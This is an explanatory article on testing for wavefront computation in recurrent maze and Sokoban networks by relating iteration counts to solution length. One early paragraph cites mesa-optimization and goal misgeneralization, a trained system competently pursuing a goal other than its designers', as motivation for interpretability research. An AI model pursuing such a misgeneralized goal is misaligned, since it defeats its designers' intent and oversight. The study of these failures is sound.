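# Iteration Counts and Path Length as a Test for Wavefront Computation in Recurrent Networks

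## Mazes, Sokoban and networks that can be run for longer

Wavefront computation solves problems on a grid by having every cell repeatedly update its state from the states of the cells next to it, so that the result spreads outward from a starting point. A recurrent neural network, which applies the same layers to its own output many times, could in principle compute this way. Some recurrent networks do solve more mazes, or more levels of the box-pushing game Sokoban, when researchers run them for more steps, but this improvement alone doesn't show what the extra steps accomplish. Because a spreading front takes longer to reach a distant goal than a near one, researchers can test for wavefront computation by comparing the number of steps a network needs with the length of the solution.

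### Search or habit

A network that solves mazes may be carrying out a general procedure for finding routes. Or it may have learned heuristics in training, such as avoiding short blind alleys or preferring corridors that point towards the goal, which happen to work on the mazes it usually gets. Both can produce the same results on familiar mazes, so we can't tell from the network's success on those mazes which one it uses.

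In AI safety, the difference is relevant to mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system which itself optimizes for some goal. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, take the term from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and describe mesa-optimizers as AIs that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Such a system may acquire a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, and could then pursue the wrong goal competently, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Taufeeque and colleagues think that understanding how networks plan and how they represent their objective could help people detect or correct such failures.

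The same paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network can therefore hold a plan without having searched for it. Mazes and Sokoban are good tests for such questions because a conventional program can solve a maze exactly and the networks are small. The main Sokoban network in the paper has 1.29 million parameters.

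In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed judging planning by an agent's behavior. One of their three criteria is that a planning agent should make good use of additional thinking time. Comparing the network's steps with solution length makes this criterion more precise, because a hypothesis about the network's procedure must then predict how much time each problem should take.

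### A block of layers in a loop

A convolutional network stores a list of numbers for every pixel of an image. Each layer computes a new list for a pixel from the lists in a small patch around it, usually three pixels by three, and uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at every position. A network made only of such layers can therefore accept images of any size. A single 3×3 layer moves information by at most one pixel in any direction, which limits how fast a wavefront can travel.

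In an ordinary feed-forward network each layer has weights of its own, and the image passes through the layers once, in order. A recurrent convolutional network instead contains a block of layers that it applies repeatedly, and the output of one pass becomes the input of the next. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, write the computation as

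uⱼ = T(uⱼ₋₁, d) for j = 1, …, K, and answer = P(u_K).

Here d is the maze image, T is the repeated block, uⱼ is the network's internal state after j applications of T, and P is a short stack of layers that turns the state into an answer. Because d appears inside T, the block receives the original maze each time. Each application of T is one iteration, and the iteration budget K is the number of iterations the network runs before its answer is read.

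Nothing inside T depends on K, the number of iterations. In the maze networks of *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), the block has four layers, with one layer before it and three after, so a network run for 20 iterations is 1 + 4·20 + 3 = 84 layers deep. Changing K to 25 gives a 104-layer network with the same weights. An 84-layer feed-forward network can't be extended this way because it has no weights for an 85th layer, and a second pass through one of its existing layers would give that layer a kind of input it never received in training.

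Sharing weights lets a network run for longer, but the extra iterations may not help, and iteration 25 could in principle spoil an answer that was right at iteration 20. Still, the gains can be large. The networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) were trained only on 9×9 mazes and solved mazes as large as 201×201.

### Mazes as pictures

A maze network takes a colour picture with black walls, white corridors, and one red and one green square marking the two ends of the route. It returns a mask, a black-and-white picture of the same size in which the squares on the shortest route are white. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and their co-authors count an answer as correct only if every pixel of the mask is right.

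An experimenter can apply P after any iteration to see how the answer develops. The stopping time for a given maze is the first iteration from which the answer stays correct, so a mask that is only briefly correct does not count. For networks that halt on their own, the stopping time is the iteration at which they halt.

The structure of the pictures matters for any measurement of speed. In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) generate each maze by running a randomized depth-first search on a square lattice of cells. The search moves from cell to unvisited cell, opening a passage at each move and backing up whenever it has no unvisited neighbor, until every cell belongs to the maze. The result is a perfect maze, one without loops, so exactly one route joins any two cells and there is only one correct mask.

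The program draws each lattice cell and each possible passage between neighbouring cells as one square. Passage squares are white if the passage is open and black if it is not. A row of 5 cells has 4 possible passages, so it takes up 9 squares. Knutson and colleagues give the general formula as n = 2·grid − 1, where grid is the number of lattice cells along a side and n is the number of squares along a side. A "9×9 maze" is therefore a maze on a 5×5 lattice, with 25 cells and 24 open passages, and neighbouring cells lie two squares apart. The start cell in the training mazes always has exactly one open neighbour, which affects what the networks learn.

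With one pixel per square, neighbouring lattice cells are two pixels apart. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) seem to count this way in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, since they find that eight 3×3 layers are enough to cover a 9×9 maze. But the released dataset draws each square as 2×2 pixels and adds a border three pixels wide, so a 9×9 maze becomes a 24×24 image and neighbouring cells are four pixels apart. Solution length, the number of moves on the shortest route from start to goal, also doubles if one counts squares instead of lattice cells. These choices change the slope of stopping time against solution length, but not whether stopping time grows with it. A speed in "cells per iteration" is therefore ambiguous unless one knows whether "cells" means lattice cells or squares.

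### A flood through the corridors

The standard way to find a shortest route through a maze is breadth-first search, which Edward Moore applied to mazes in 1959. It works like a flood. The start gets the number 0, its open neighbours get 1, their open neighbours that have no number yet get 2, and so on, so that the search reaches every square in order of its distance from the start. Here is a small perfect maze, a 3×3 lattice drawn on 5×5 squares, with S for the start, G for the goal and # for walls:

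```
S  .  .  .  .
#  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  G  #  .
```

Filling in the numbers by hand gives:

```
 0   1   2   3   4
 #   #   #   #   5
10   9   8   7   6
11   #   #   #   7
12  13  14   #   8
```

For six rounds the flood has only one path to follow. In round 7 it splits, and two squares receive a 7. The lower branch ends at 8 in the bottom right corner, while the other runs back to the left and reaches the goal in round 14. To recover the route, one starts at the goal and repeatedly moves to the neighbour whose number is one lower.

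The left-hand square in the third row is only two squares below the start, but the flood takes ten rounds to reach it, so distance along the corridors can be much greater than distance across the picture. A network's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a given output cell, grows with distance across the picture, while a flood advances along the corridors.

An ordinary computer program handles the squares one after another and keeps a queue of those still to visit, so its running time depends on how many squares it visits in all. A grid on which all squares update at once needs no queue. Let v₀ be 0 at the start and infinite everywhere else, and let every open square x apply the rule

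vₜ₊₁(x) = the smaller of vₜ(x) and 1 + (the lowest vₜ among the open neighbours of x).

After t rounds, every square within t moves of the start has its final number, and all the others are still at infinity. The time now depends only on distance, no matter how many branches the flood fills. A convolutional layer has the right form for such a rule because it also updates every position at once from nearby positions.

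Wavefront computation generalizes this example to any process in which each cell updates from its neighbours, so that a front of settled cells, whose states no longer change, advances along open corridors at a bounded speed. The cells do not have to store distances. A mark for "reached" would be enough, and the front could also start from the goal. The propagation speed is the number of cells the front advances per iteration. It is 1 in the example if a round counts as an iteration, and it could be higher in a network whose block has several layers. If the network also has to trace the route back by local steps, it needs a second sweep of the same length, but the total number of iterations still grows in proportion to the length of the route.

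If a network solves mazes by wavefront computation, its stopping time should rise roughly linearly with solution length.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can push a box but cannot pull it, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues use computer-generated levels on a 10×10 board with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, which leaves a playable area of 8×8. Each move costs 0.1 points. Putting a box on a target earns 1 point, removing it again loses 1, and finishing the level earns 10. A solution in 30 moves, the median solution length in their main training set, thus brings 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points if the player places each box once. (Guez and colleagues give the cost of a step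 as 0.01 in their version, which makes dawdling ten times cheaper.)

Solution length here means the number of moves in the level's shortest solution. This is less simple than the length of a corridor, because a breadth-first search for the shortest solution would have to search the space of game positions rather than the board. Even in an empty 8×8 area, there are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and a player. A network with one set of numbers per square cannot give each of these positions its own cell. Whatever spreads across the board in a Sokoban network must therefore be coarser, perhaps the routes of individual boxes, so the prediction from mazes applies only loosely.

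The agent in both papers is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues designed. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory, which is a grid of stored numbers. At each pass, learned gates control what the layer keeps and what it overwrites. DRC(D,N) stacks D such layers and runs the stack N times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues mostly study DRC(3,3), in which every move follows nine layers of sequential computation. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue after the agent starts walking. Final layers turn the memory into a choice among the four directions and an estimate of future reward.

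Each ConvLSTM layer in the DRC also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board, so information does not pass only from neighbour to neighbour. Guez and colleagues added these inputs to let information travel faster than the convolutions allow. The agent learns by trial and error from rewards alone. It has no built-in model of the game's rules and no hand-written search procedure.

A tick is one pass through the DRC's D layers and corresponds to one iteration of a maze network. Maze networks run all their iterations on one picture and then give one answer, and the experimenter can choose the number of iterations. The DRC runs a fixed number of ticks, acts, and then receives a new picture. An environment step is one move of the game together with its ticks. A DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per move, so after ten moves it has run 30 ticks.

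Experimenters give the agent more time without rebuilding it by inserting thinking steps, usually at the start of a level. In a thinking step, the agent receives the same picture again and runs its usual ticks, but the experimenter discards the action it chooses, so the level doesn't change. Six thinking steps give DRC(3,3) 18 extra ticks before its first real move. Guez and colleagues did this by replacing the agent's action with a NOOP, an action that leaves the game unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent had four moves and no NOOP, but it sometimes gained extra ticks by walking in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points a step.

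## From the speed of information to the number of iterations

The prediction that stopping time grows with solution length follows from three premises: information moves only a short distance in each iteration, the network passes it along open cells at a steady speed, and the answer becomes correct only once the front has covered the route.

Suppose the network spends its first a₀ iterations on work that has nothing to do with the length of the route, such as separating walls from corridors. After that, a front advances by v cells per iteration. By iteration j it has covered v·(j − a₀) cells, so it reaches the end of a route of L moves when v·(j − a₀) = L. If the network needs another a₁ iterations to turn the result into a clean mask, the stopping time is

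T ≈ a + L/v, where a = a₀ + a₁.

On a plot of stopping time against solution length, this is a straight line with slope 1/v that crosses the vertical axis at a. With a = 5 and v = 1, a route of 10 moves takes 15 iterations and a route of 100 moves takes 105, so a route ten times as long takes seven times as many iterations. The slope is therefore a better measure of speed than the ratio of iterations to moves, especially on small mazes, where the overhead a can make up much of the total. If the network also traces the route back from the goal at the same speed, the slope becomes 2/v.

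### How each premise can fail

Information moves only a short distance per iteration if the repeated block contains only ordinary convolutions. If the block has s layers of 3×3 filters, a pixel's new state can depend only on pixels at most s away. Designers can easily remove this limit, for example by using dilated filters, which read pixels with gaps between them, so each layer carries information further. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried such filters on prefix sums, a task in which each output bit is 1 if the input string has an odd number of ones up to that position. The last output bit therefore depends on every input bit. Networks with dilated filters could fit strings of N bits with fewer than N layers, which the paper notes is impossible with ordinary filters.

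Even when information moves only locally, it doesn't have to follow the corridors. A filter applies the same weights to black and white pixels, so the architecture doesn't stop a signal from crossing a wall, and the network has to learn to block it.

Training can produce such a rule, at least in Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a DRC(3,3) agent. Some of the numbers the agent stores for each square represent a planned direction. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means a box on that square will go right. Certain 3×3 filters copy such a value to the next square in the same direction, so the plan grows one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At walls and targets, other parts of the network add negative values that cancel the copy and stop the path. The researchers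 found the same kind of filter in four other independently trained agents.

This is close to a wavefront rule with barriers, though maze networks may have learned something else. The wavefront's speed may also vary, because the filters that carry a path round a corner have smaller weights than the ones that carry it straight on. A winding route could therefore take longer than a straight one with the same number of moves.

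A front may also fade before it arrives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues gave their agent a new output stage that accepts larger boards, and tested it on levels where the route zigzags through parallel lanes. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. If speed had been the only limit, more steps should have helped. In the later paper, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent could then sustain longer paths and solved a 40×40 level. The formula for T therefore holds only if the signal also keeps its strength over the whole route.

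The remaining premise is that the answer becomes correct only when the front has covered the route. A lucky guess can produce a correct answer earlier in some mazes, but not in all of them. Suppose the start leads to a fork with two branches, each L moves long, and two mazes differ only in which branch ends at the goal. The first cell of the left branch belongs on the route only if the goal is on the left. If information travels only along corridors at speed v, the goal's location can't affect that cell for about L/v iterations. Until then the network gives the cell the same colour in both mazes, so one of the two masks is wrong. A lucky guess can therefore shorten the stopping time in only one of the two mazes.

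Starting a front from each end doesn't help either. The two fronts would meet in the middle in half the time, but the result would then have to travel back to the cells beside the fork, which takes just as long.

The argument is weaker when the wrong branch is short. If the left branch is a dead end three moves long, information from its end reaches the fork after about 3/v iterations. That is enough to determine that the route goes right, however far away the goal is. A network that solved mazes by closing dead ends could therefore finish well before a front from the goal arrived.

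### Five pixels per iteration

The number of layers in the repeated block sets an upper limit on v. The DT-Recall ("Deep Thinking" with recall) networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* have the four-layer block of the earlier maze networks plus a fifth layer that merges the original maze into the network's state at each iteration. The paper counts 2,000 iterations as 10,004 layers, five per iteration plus four outside the loop. With 3×3 filters throughout, information can move at most five pixels per iteration.

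Each square in the released mazes is two pixels wide, so five pixels span 2.5 squares, or 1.25 lattice cells. If each square were one pixel wide, the same network could cover 2.5 lattice cells per iteration, so getting the scale wrong in this way would double the estimated limit. The older four-layer block can move information four pixels, which is exactly one lattice cell.

Bends lower the minimum number of iterations, because a 3×3 filter also passes information diagonally and a front can save up to two pixels by cutting each corner. For DT-Recall, a route of L lattice moves with B bends takes at least about (4L − 2B)/5 iterations. The minimum is about 0.8 iterations per move in a straight corridor and 0.4 in a staircase-shaped corridor that turns at every cell.

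"One cell per step" is therefore a rule of thumb that researchers have to calibrate for each network. If a DT-Recall network's stopping time rose by two iterations for every extra lattice move, its front would advance half a cell per iteration, well below the limit. A slope of 0.3 iterations per move would be too small for any front that follows the corridors, whatever their shape.

### Across the picture and along the corridors

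The five-pixel limit also determines how fast the receptive field grows, regardless of walls. After K iterations, an output pixel can depend on anything within 5K + 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, counting the four layers outside the loop. A 59×59 maze is an image 124 pixels wide, so DT-Recall needs 24 iterations before every pixel can affect every other.

A front may need far longer. The most extreme case is a serpentine maze, with one corridor that runs along the top row of the lattice, drops down a row, runs back, and so on to the bottom. In a 59×59 maze the lattice is 30×30, so this corridor has 900 cells, and the route from one end to the other has 899 moves and 58 bends. A front at top speed needs about 696 iterations to cover it. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

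| Maze | Image width in pixels | Iterations to span the image | Moves in the serpentine | Fewest iterations for a front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 13×13 | 32 | 6 | 48 | 33 |
| 59×59 | 124 | 24 | 899 | 696 |
| 201×201 | 408 | 81 | 10,200 | 8,080 |

A plain serpentine with the start at one end and the goal at the other would be a poor test, however, because every open square is on the route. A network that coloured all corridors white would be right immediately. A better version puts the start on a short side passage halfway along the corridor and the goal at either end. Each branch then has about 450 moves, and a front needs about 350 iterations to carry information from one end to the fork. Two such mazes can be identical except for which end holds the goal.

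In this example, only a need for iterations beyond the 24th is evidence of a wavefront, because earlier iterations may help simply by bringing more of the picture into range. Even then, the network might be slow for some other reason. The test can rule out a wavefront more decisively than it can support one. After 100 iterations a front could have covered only about 130 cells, so a network that had solved both versions by then would not be using a front that follows the corridors.

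The small mazes used in training are much less informative. On a 9×9 maze the network covers the image in 4 iterations, and the longest possible route requires only 16. Most routes are shorter, so the two explanations differ over only a few iterations.

In prefix sums, the two explanations can't be separated. The input is a line of bits without walls, so the distance across it is also the distance a front must travel. But Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that a wide receptive field isn't enough for this task. Their 68-layer feed-forward networks had the same receptive field as recurrent networks run for 16 iterations. After training on 32-bit strings, the recurrent networks still solved far more of the longer strings than the feed-forward networks did.

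The same paper's maze results with dilated filters also suggest that more than coverage matters. Ordinary filters can already span the 32-pixel image at a depth of 36 layers, but recurrent networks of that depth solved 23% of 13×13 mazes with ordinary filters and 50.5% with dilated ones. Dilation may have helped by letting a front move faster along the corridors. But it also changed what the networks could learn from the small training mazes, so the results only hint at this explanation.

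### Why the limit is not the actual speed

The forked-maze argument is an example of a standard argument in distributed computing, the study of processors that exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. After r rounds, a processor's state can depend only on processors at most r steps away. So if two networks are identical within r steps of a processor but require different outputs from it, no r-round procedure can be correct on both.

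Graph neural networks have the same limit, since they work by passing numbers between the connected points of a graph. An experimenter could turn a maze into a graph with a point for each lattice cell and a connection for each open passage, so that information could travel only along the corridors. On the forked serpentine, such a network would need about 450 rounds to answer correctly in both versions, whatever it had learned.

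For a convolutional network that receives the maze as an image, the same reasoning gives a much weaker lower bound on the number of iterations, because the network's neighbourhoods extend across walls. The architecture allows information to travel between any two pixels of a 59×59 maze in at most about 24 iterations. The figure of 350 also depends on the network having learned to pass information only along open cells. So if an image network needs hundreds of iterations on such a maze, it must be because of what it learned.

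A lower bound excludes faster solutions, but a network may take far more iterations than the bound requires. To compute prefix sums on a 512-bit string, a network must carry information from the first bit across 511 positions to the last, which takes at least 102 iterations with five layers per iteration. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* reports results for two groups of DT-Recall networks with the same architecture, and therefore the same minimum, but different training. One group was trained only on its answer after 30 iterations, and its accuracy on 512-bit strings peaked at iteration 466. The other group was run for a random number of iterations during training and then rewarded for reaching the answer within a random number of further iterations. Its accuracy peaked at iteration 237, about half as many.

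The slower group's speed is close to the speed its training required. It learned to solve 32-bit strings in 30 iterations, or 1.07 bits per iteration, and it took 466 iterations on 512-bit strings, or 1.10 bits per iteration. This may be a coincidence, and the iteration with the highest accuracy is only a rough measure of stopping time. Still, training evaluated the network's output only after 30 iterations, so it did not reward finishing earlier.

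An earlier network from Schwarzschild and colleagues had fewer iterations to spare, with 10 iterations for 32 bits and only four layers in its block. On a 40-bit string, it settled the bits in order and finished in iteration 11, a rate of about 3.6 bits per iteration, close to its maximum of four.

Because training affects the speed so much, the wavefront hypothesis predicts a straight line but not its slope, which makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Experimenters can make the test stricter by estimating a and v from mazes with short routes and using those values to predict the stopping times on mazes with long ones.

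### Shortcuts in Sokoban agents and in attention

The calculation gives a different result for the Sokoban agent DRC(3,3). Its nine layers per environment step all use 3×3 filters, and in the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, each square of the board is one pixel, so information can move nine squares per environment step. Playable squares are at most seven apart in either direction, so one environment step is enough for any playable square to affect any other. If several more thinking steps still help the agent, the reason can't be that information needs them to cross the board.

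A plan may spread more slowly than nine squares per environment step. A path-extending filter that works within one layer acts once per tick, so it extends the plan by three squares per step. The plan can spread at nine squares per step only if each layer passes it to the next. An 18-square box route would take six steps at three squares per step and two steps at nine, or half as many if it grew from both ends.

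The DRC also violates the assumption that updates are local, because every layer receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board, through a connection Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject. The network combines these numbers, two for each of a layer's 32 channels, using learned weights and sends the result to every square at the next tick. A change in one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner one tick later, regardless of distance or walls.

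But this connection loses most of the information about position. A high maximum shows that some square has a high value but not which one, unless the network has learned to encode locations in the values. Pool-and-inject therefore seems better suited to sending a simple signal everywhere than to laying out a route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that four channels in the agent they analysed use it this way, to spread the next move from the player's square to the whole board. When they changed these channels to indicate a different move, the agent made that move in 99.7% of cases.

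Guez and colleagues found that agents without the pool-and-inject connection learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Experimenters could therefore train a strictly local agent and test the prediction on it. The standard DRC still can't be treated as local, because an agent that has the connection may depend on it.

Attention, the central mechanism of transformer networks, removes the limit on how far information can travel in one layer. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from all the others, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. Unlike pool-and-inject, it can single out one distant cell and read from it directly. A transformer that received a whole maze could pass information between the start and the goal in one layer, whatever the distance between them. It might still learn to follow the route cell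 by cell, in which case the number of iterations would grow with solution length even though the architecture didn't require it. But it could also learn to join ever longer stretches of corridor, and would then need far fewer iterations on long routes.

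## How the iteration count should grow under different algorithms

A straight-line relation between stopping time and solution length is evidence for a flood only if other ways of solving a maze would produce a different pattern. The maze below is enough to compare them. It has 51 open cells, and the route from the start S to the goal G takes 20 moves. A dead-end branch of 30 cells leaves the route at its halfway point, the junction J.

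```
S ---- 10 moves ---- J ---- 10 moves ---- G
                     |
                  30 cells
                     |
                 (dead end)
```

The counts below assume that whatever spreads or walks through the maze moves one cell per iteration. They leave out the fixed overhead *a* from the linear law.

### Floods and value iteration

A flood from S, which numbers each cell by its distance from the start, reaches J in iteration 10 and G in iteration 20, but the numbers don't yet mark the route. J has two neighbours with the number 11, one towards G and one in the branch, and nothing next to J distinguishes them. A second rule marks the route by adding each cell that has a neighbour already on the route whose number is one higher. The marks start at G and reach S in iteration 40.

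Flooding from both ends needs no second pass if each cell records the side from which each flood arrived. In a perfect maze, a cell between S and G lies on the route exactly when the two floods enter it from different sides. Both floods enter the branch from J, so its cells stay unmarked. The floods meet at J in iteration 10, and the marked part of the route grows outwards from there until it reaches S and G in iteration 20.

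Value iteration is a planning method from reinforcement learning in which every cell stores an estimate of the reward obtainable from there. Let the goal keep the value 1, let all other cells start at 0, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1. Each cell other than the goal then applies the rule

Vₜ₊₁(x) = γ · (the highest Vₜ among the open neighbours of x).

After t iterations, every cell at a distance d ≤ t from the goal has its final value, γᵈ. The values spread like a flood from the goal, but with different numbers, so the value at S, 20 steps away, is final in iteration 20. An agent can then reach the goal by always stepping to the neighbour with the highest value. A network that has to mark the whole route by local steps needs another 20 iterations.

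None of these counts depends on the branch, but the halting time of a network that stops on its own can. A flood from S also runs down the branch and reaches the tip in iteration 40, after it has reached G. A network that halted only when its state stopped changing would therefore take longer in mazes with deeper dead ends. For such a network, an experimenter should also record the first iteration from which the mask stays correct.

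### Closing dead ends

In each iteration, dead-end filling closes every open cell, other than S and G, that has at most one open neighbour. In the example, the tip of the branch closes in iteration 1, the cell before it in iteration 2, and the cell next to J in iteration 30. J still has two open neighbours, so it stays open and the filling stops. The remaining open cells are the route, so no marking pass is needed.

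This count does not depend on the length of the route. Yet filling is also a wavefront computation, with a front of closed cells that starts at the dead ends. The iteration count therefore grows linearly with solution length for floods that have to cover the route, but it can grow differently for a wavefront that starts elsewhere.

Where a branch forks, its arms fill in parallel, and the cell at the fork fills only after the longer arm has. If the 30 cells formed a stem of 10 cells with two arms of 10 each, filling them would take 20 iterations. The iteration count therefore depends on the depth of the deepest dead end, measured as the number of moves from the route to its farthest tip.

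### Joining stretches of path

Path doubling works on pairs of cells. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write it as a table B in which B₀(i, j) is true if i and j are the same point or direct neighbours. Each round then applies the rule

Bₜ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some point k, Bₜ(i, k) and Bₜ(k, j) are both true.

After one round, the table contains all connections of up to 2 moves. This limit doubles with each round, reaching 16 moves after four rounds and 32 after five, so the connection between S and G appears in round 5.

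In a perfect maze, this table doesn't give the route, since every cell is connected to every other. A maze solver could store distances instead and replace each entry d(i, j) with the smallest sum d(i, k) + d(k, j) over all cells k. A cell x lies on the route if d(S, x) + d(x, G) = d(S, G), and checking this takes one more step.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows how much the iteration count depends on the update rule. It analyses an attention block that a model applies repeatedly to a table of pairs. With one rule, each loop extends the best known routes by one connection, as in the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, and the table is final within n − 2 loops for n points. With another, each loop doubles the length of the routes covered, so log₂(n − 1) loops, rounded up, are enough. For 51 points, the first rule needs at most 49 loops and the second at most 6.

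Doubling requires a lot of memory because each cell has to hold a number for every other cell. In the example, the table has 51² = 2,601 entries. A maze network with a fixed number of channels per pixel can't store that many numbers for mazes of every size. Ordinary convolutions also move information too slowly to combine records from distant cells. Doubling is therefore a serious candidate for networks with attention, but not for purely convolutional ones.

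### Walking and best-first search

A depth-first walk has only one active cell at a time. It moves to an open neighbour it hasn't visited or, if there is none, goes back to the cell it came from. If it takes the correct turn at J, it arrives in 20 iterations. Otherwise it walks 30 cells into the branch and 30 back, and arrives in 80. The walk can mark cells as it enters them and unmark them as it backs out, so the route is fully marked when it arrives. Exploring a branch and returning takes two iterations per cell, whatever the branch's shape, so the forked branch above would still add 60 iterations.

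If the walk always tried left before right, mirroring the picture could change the iteration count from 20 to 80. An ideal flood or filling process would take the same time on both versions.

Looking ahead can prevent wrong turns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct transformers that search depth-first, one move at a time, and check before each move whether the goal is within a certain range. With k ≥ 3 layers the range is 1 + 2^(k−3) moves, so each extra layer roughly doubles it. The goal is 10 moves from J. Six layers give a range of 9 and seven give 17, so the walker needs seven to be sure of turning the right way. Ma and Sojoudi built the look-ahead by hand. Their proof that training produces a depth-first searcher covers only a two-layer model without look-ahead, whose first layer they fixed in advance.

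Best-first search keeps a list of reachable cells and always continues from the most promising one. A*, the best-known version, chooses the cell with the lowest sum of the moves made so far and the estimated moves still needed. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds a shortest route. In the example, it processes the 20 route cells before G and at most 10 cells of the branch, because the eleventh branch cell is 21 moves from S. At one cell per iteration, it takes between 20 and 30 iterations.

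In Sokoban the count is much less predictable, because A* would search game positions. If every position had two sensible continuations and no two continuations led to the same position, there would be about a million positions 20 moves from the start. A* could rule out anywhere from hardly any to nearly all of them, depending on how good its estimate of the moves remaining is, so two levels with equally long solutions can require very different amounts of search.

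### Changing one length at a time

In the table, L is the solution length and D is the depth of the deepest dead end. The last two columns each change one of these and hold the other fixed, with J still in the middle of the route.

| Process | Iterations | L = 20, D = 30 | L = 20, D = 60 | L = 40, D = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from one end, until it reaches the goal | L | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Flood from one end, with the route marked | 2L | 40 | 40 | 80 |
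| Flood from both ends, with the route marked | L | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Value iteration, without and with marking | L or 2L | 20 or 40 | 20 or 40 | 40 or 80 |
| Flood from the start, until no number changes | distance to the farthest cell | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Dead-end filling | D | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Path doubling | ⌈log₂ L⌉ | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Depth-first walk | L, plus twice the dead-end cells entered | 20 to 80 | 20 to 140 | 40 to 100 |
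| A*, one cell per iteration | L, plus the dead-end cells examined | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | 40 to 60 |

Doubling the branch doubles the count for filling and leaves the first four rows unchanged, while doubling the route does the opposite. Either change distinguishes flooding from filling even if the experimenter doesn't know the network's speed, because a different speed multiplies all the counts in a row by the same factor.

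The table is less useful for telling the floods apart. A flood at one cell per iteration with a marking pass takes 2L iterations, and so does a flood at half a cell per iteration without one. An experimenter has to look at the intermediate masks to distinguish them. A marking pass would colour the route backwards from the goal G, whereas a two-ended flood would colour it outwards from the middle.

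Lengthening the branch doesn't change A*'s iteration count, so A* resembles a flood here. The range of A*'s count helps to distinguish the two. Moving the branch so that it runs towards the goal would make A* search the wrong path for longer, but a flood would take the same time.

### Why larger mazes do not separate flooding from filling

The simplest experiment is to test a network on larger and larger mazes and see whether it needs more iterations. It almost certainly will, whether it floods the maze or fills dead ends. A random generator divides the extra cells of a larger maze between the route and the dead ends, so solution length and dead-end depth tend to rise together. For the same reason, a plot of iterations against solution length would slope upwards under either algorithm if it mixed mazes of different sizes.

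Among perfect mazes of the same size, however, a longer route leaves fewer cells for dead ends. A maze on an m × m lattice has m² cells. A route of L moves occupies L + 1 of them, and the remaining m² − L − 1 belong to dead ends, counting any cells beyond the goal.

A 13×13 maze, for example, has 49 lattice cells. If the route takes 40 moves, only 8 cells remain, so filling needs at most 8 iterations while a flood needs 40. If the route takes 10 moves, 38 cells remain, and filling could take up to 38 iterations while a flood takes 10. Among mazes of one size, stopping time should therefore rise with solution length under a flood, while under filling it should scatter below a ceiling that falls as solution length rises. Experimenters can look for this difference in ordinary random mazes if they compare only mazes of the same size.

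### Test sets that vary the two lengths independently

A more direct test would use a grid of mazes in which L and D each take the values 10, 20, 40 and 80 in every combination, all in pictures of the same size. The experimenter could then fit

T = a + b·L + c·D

to the stopping times. A flood predicts that c is close to zero and filling that b is. A depth-first walk that enters an unforked branch half the time would on average have b and c both equal to 1, with a wide spread. Doubling would fit the formula badly, since every doubling of L adds the same small amount.

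Such mazes are easy to draw if everything outside the route and the branch is solid wall, but they would look unlike the training mazes, whose corridors fill the whole lattice. Alternatively, the experimenter can generate many random mazes of one size and keep those with the desired L and D. These look more like the training mazes, but they also contain smaller branches that the experimenter doesn't control. In either case, the start should have only one open neighbour, as in training, because Knutson and colleagues found that two well-known maze networks made more mistakes when the start could have several.

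Earlier studies of those networks had varied only maze size. Knutson and colleagues also varied the number of openings at the start and what they call percolation, the probability that the generator opens each remaining wall after making a perfect maze. Every additional opening creates a loop. Filling can't close a loop, because each cell in the loop always keeps two open neighbours, while a flood still finds a shortest route. Mazes with loops can therefore distinguish the two processes by their answers, and with this method the researchers found that one network's output matched filling on 98.8% of mazes. However, percolation can't replace the grid, because it doesn't vary dead-end depth independently of solution length.

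Work on transformers offers a closer model for the grid. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph with one-way connections, a start and a goal, and asked for the next step. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing path from the start, whichever is shorter. Large lookaheads are exponentially rare in simple random graphs, and a model trained on such graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads. They therefore built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead up to a maximum is equally common.

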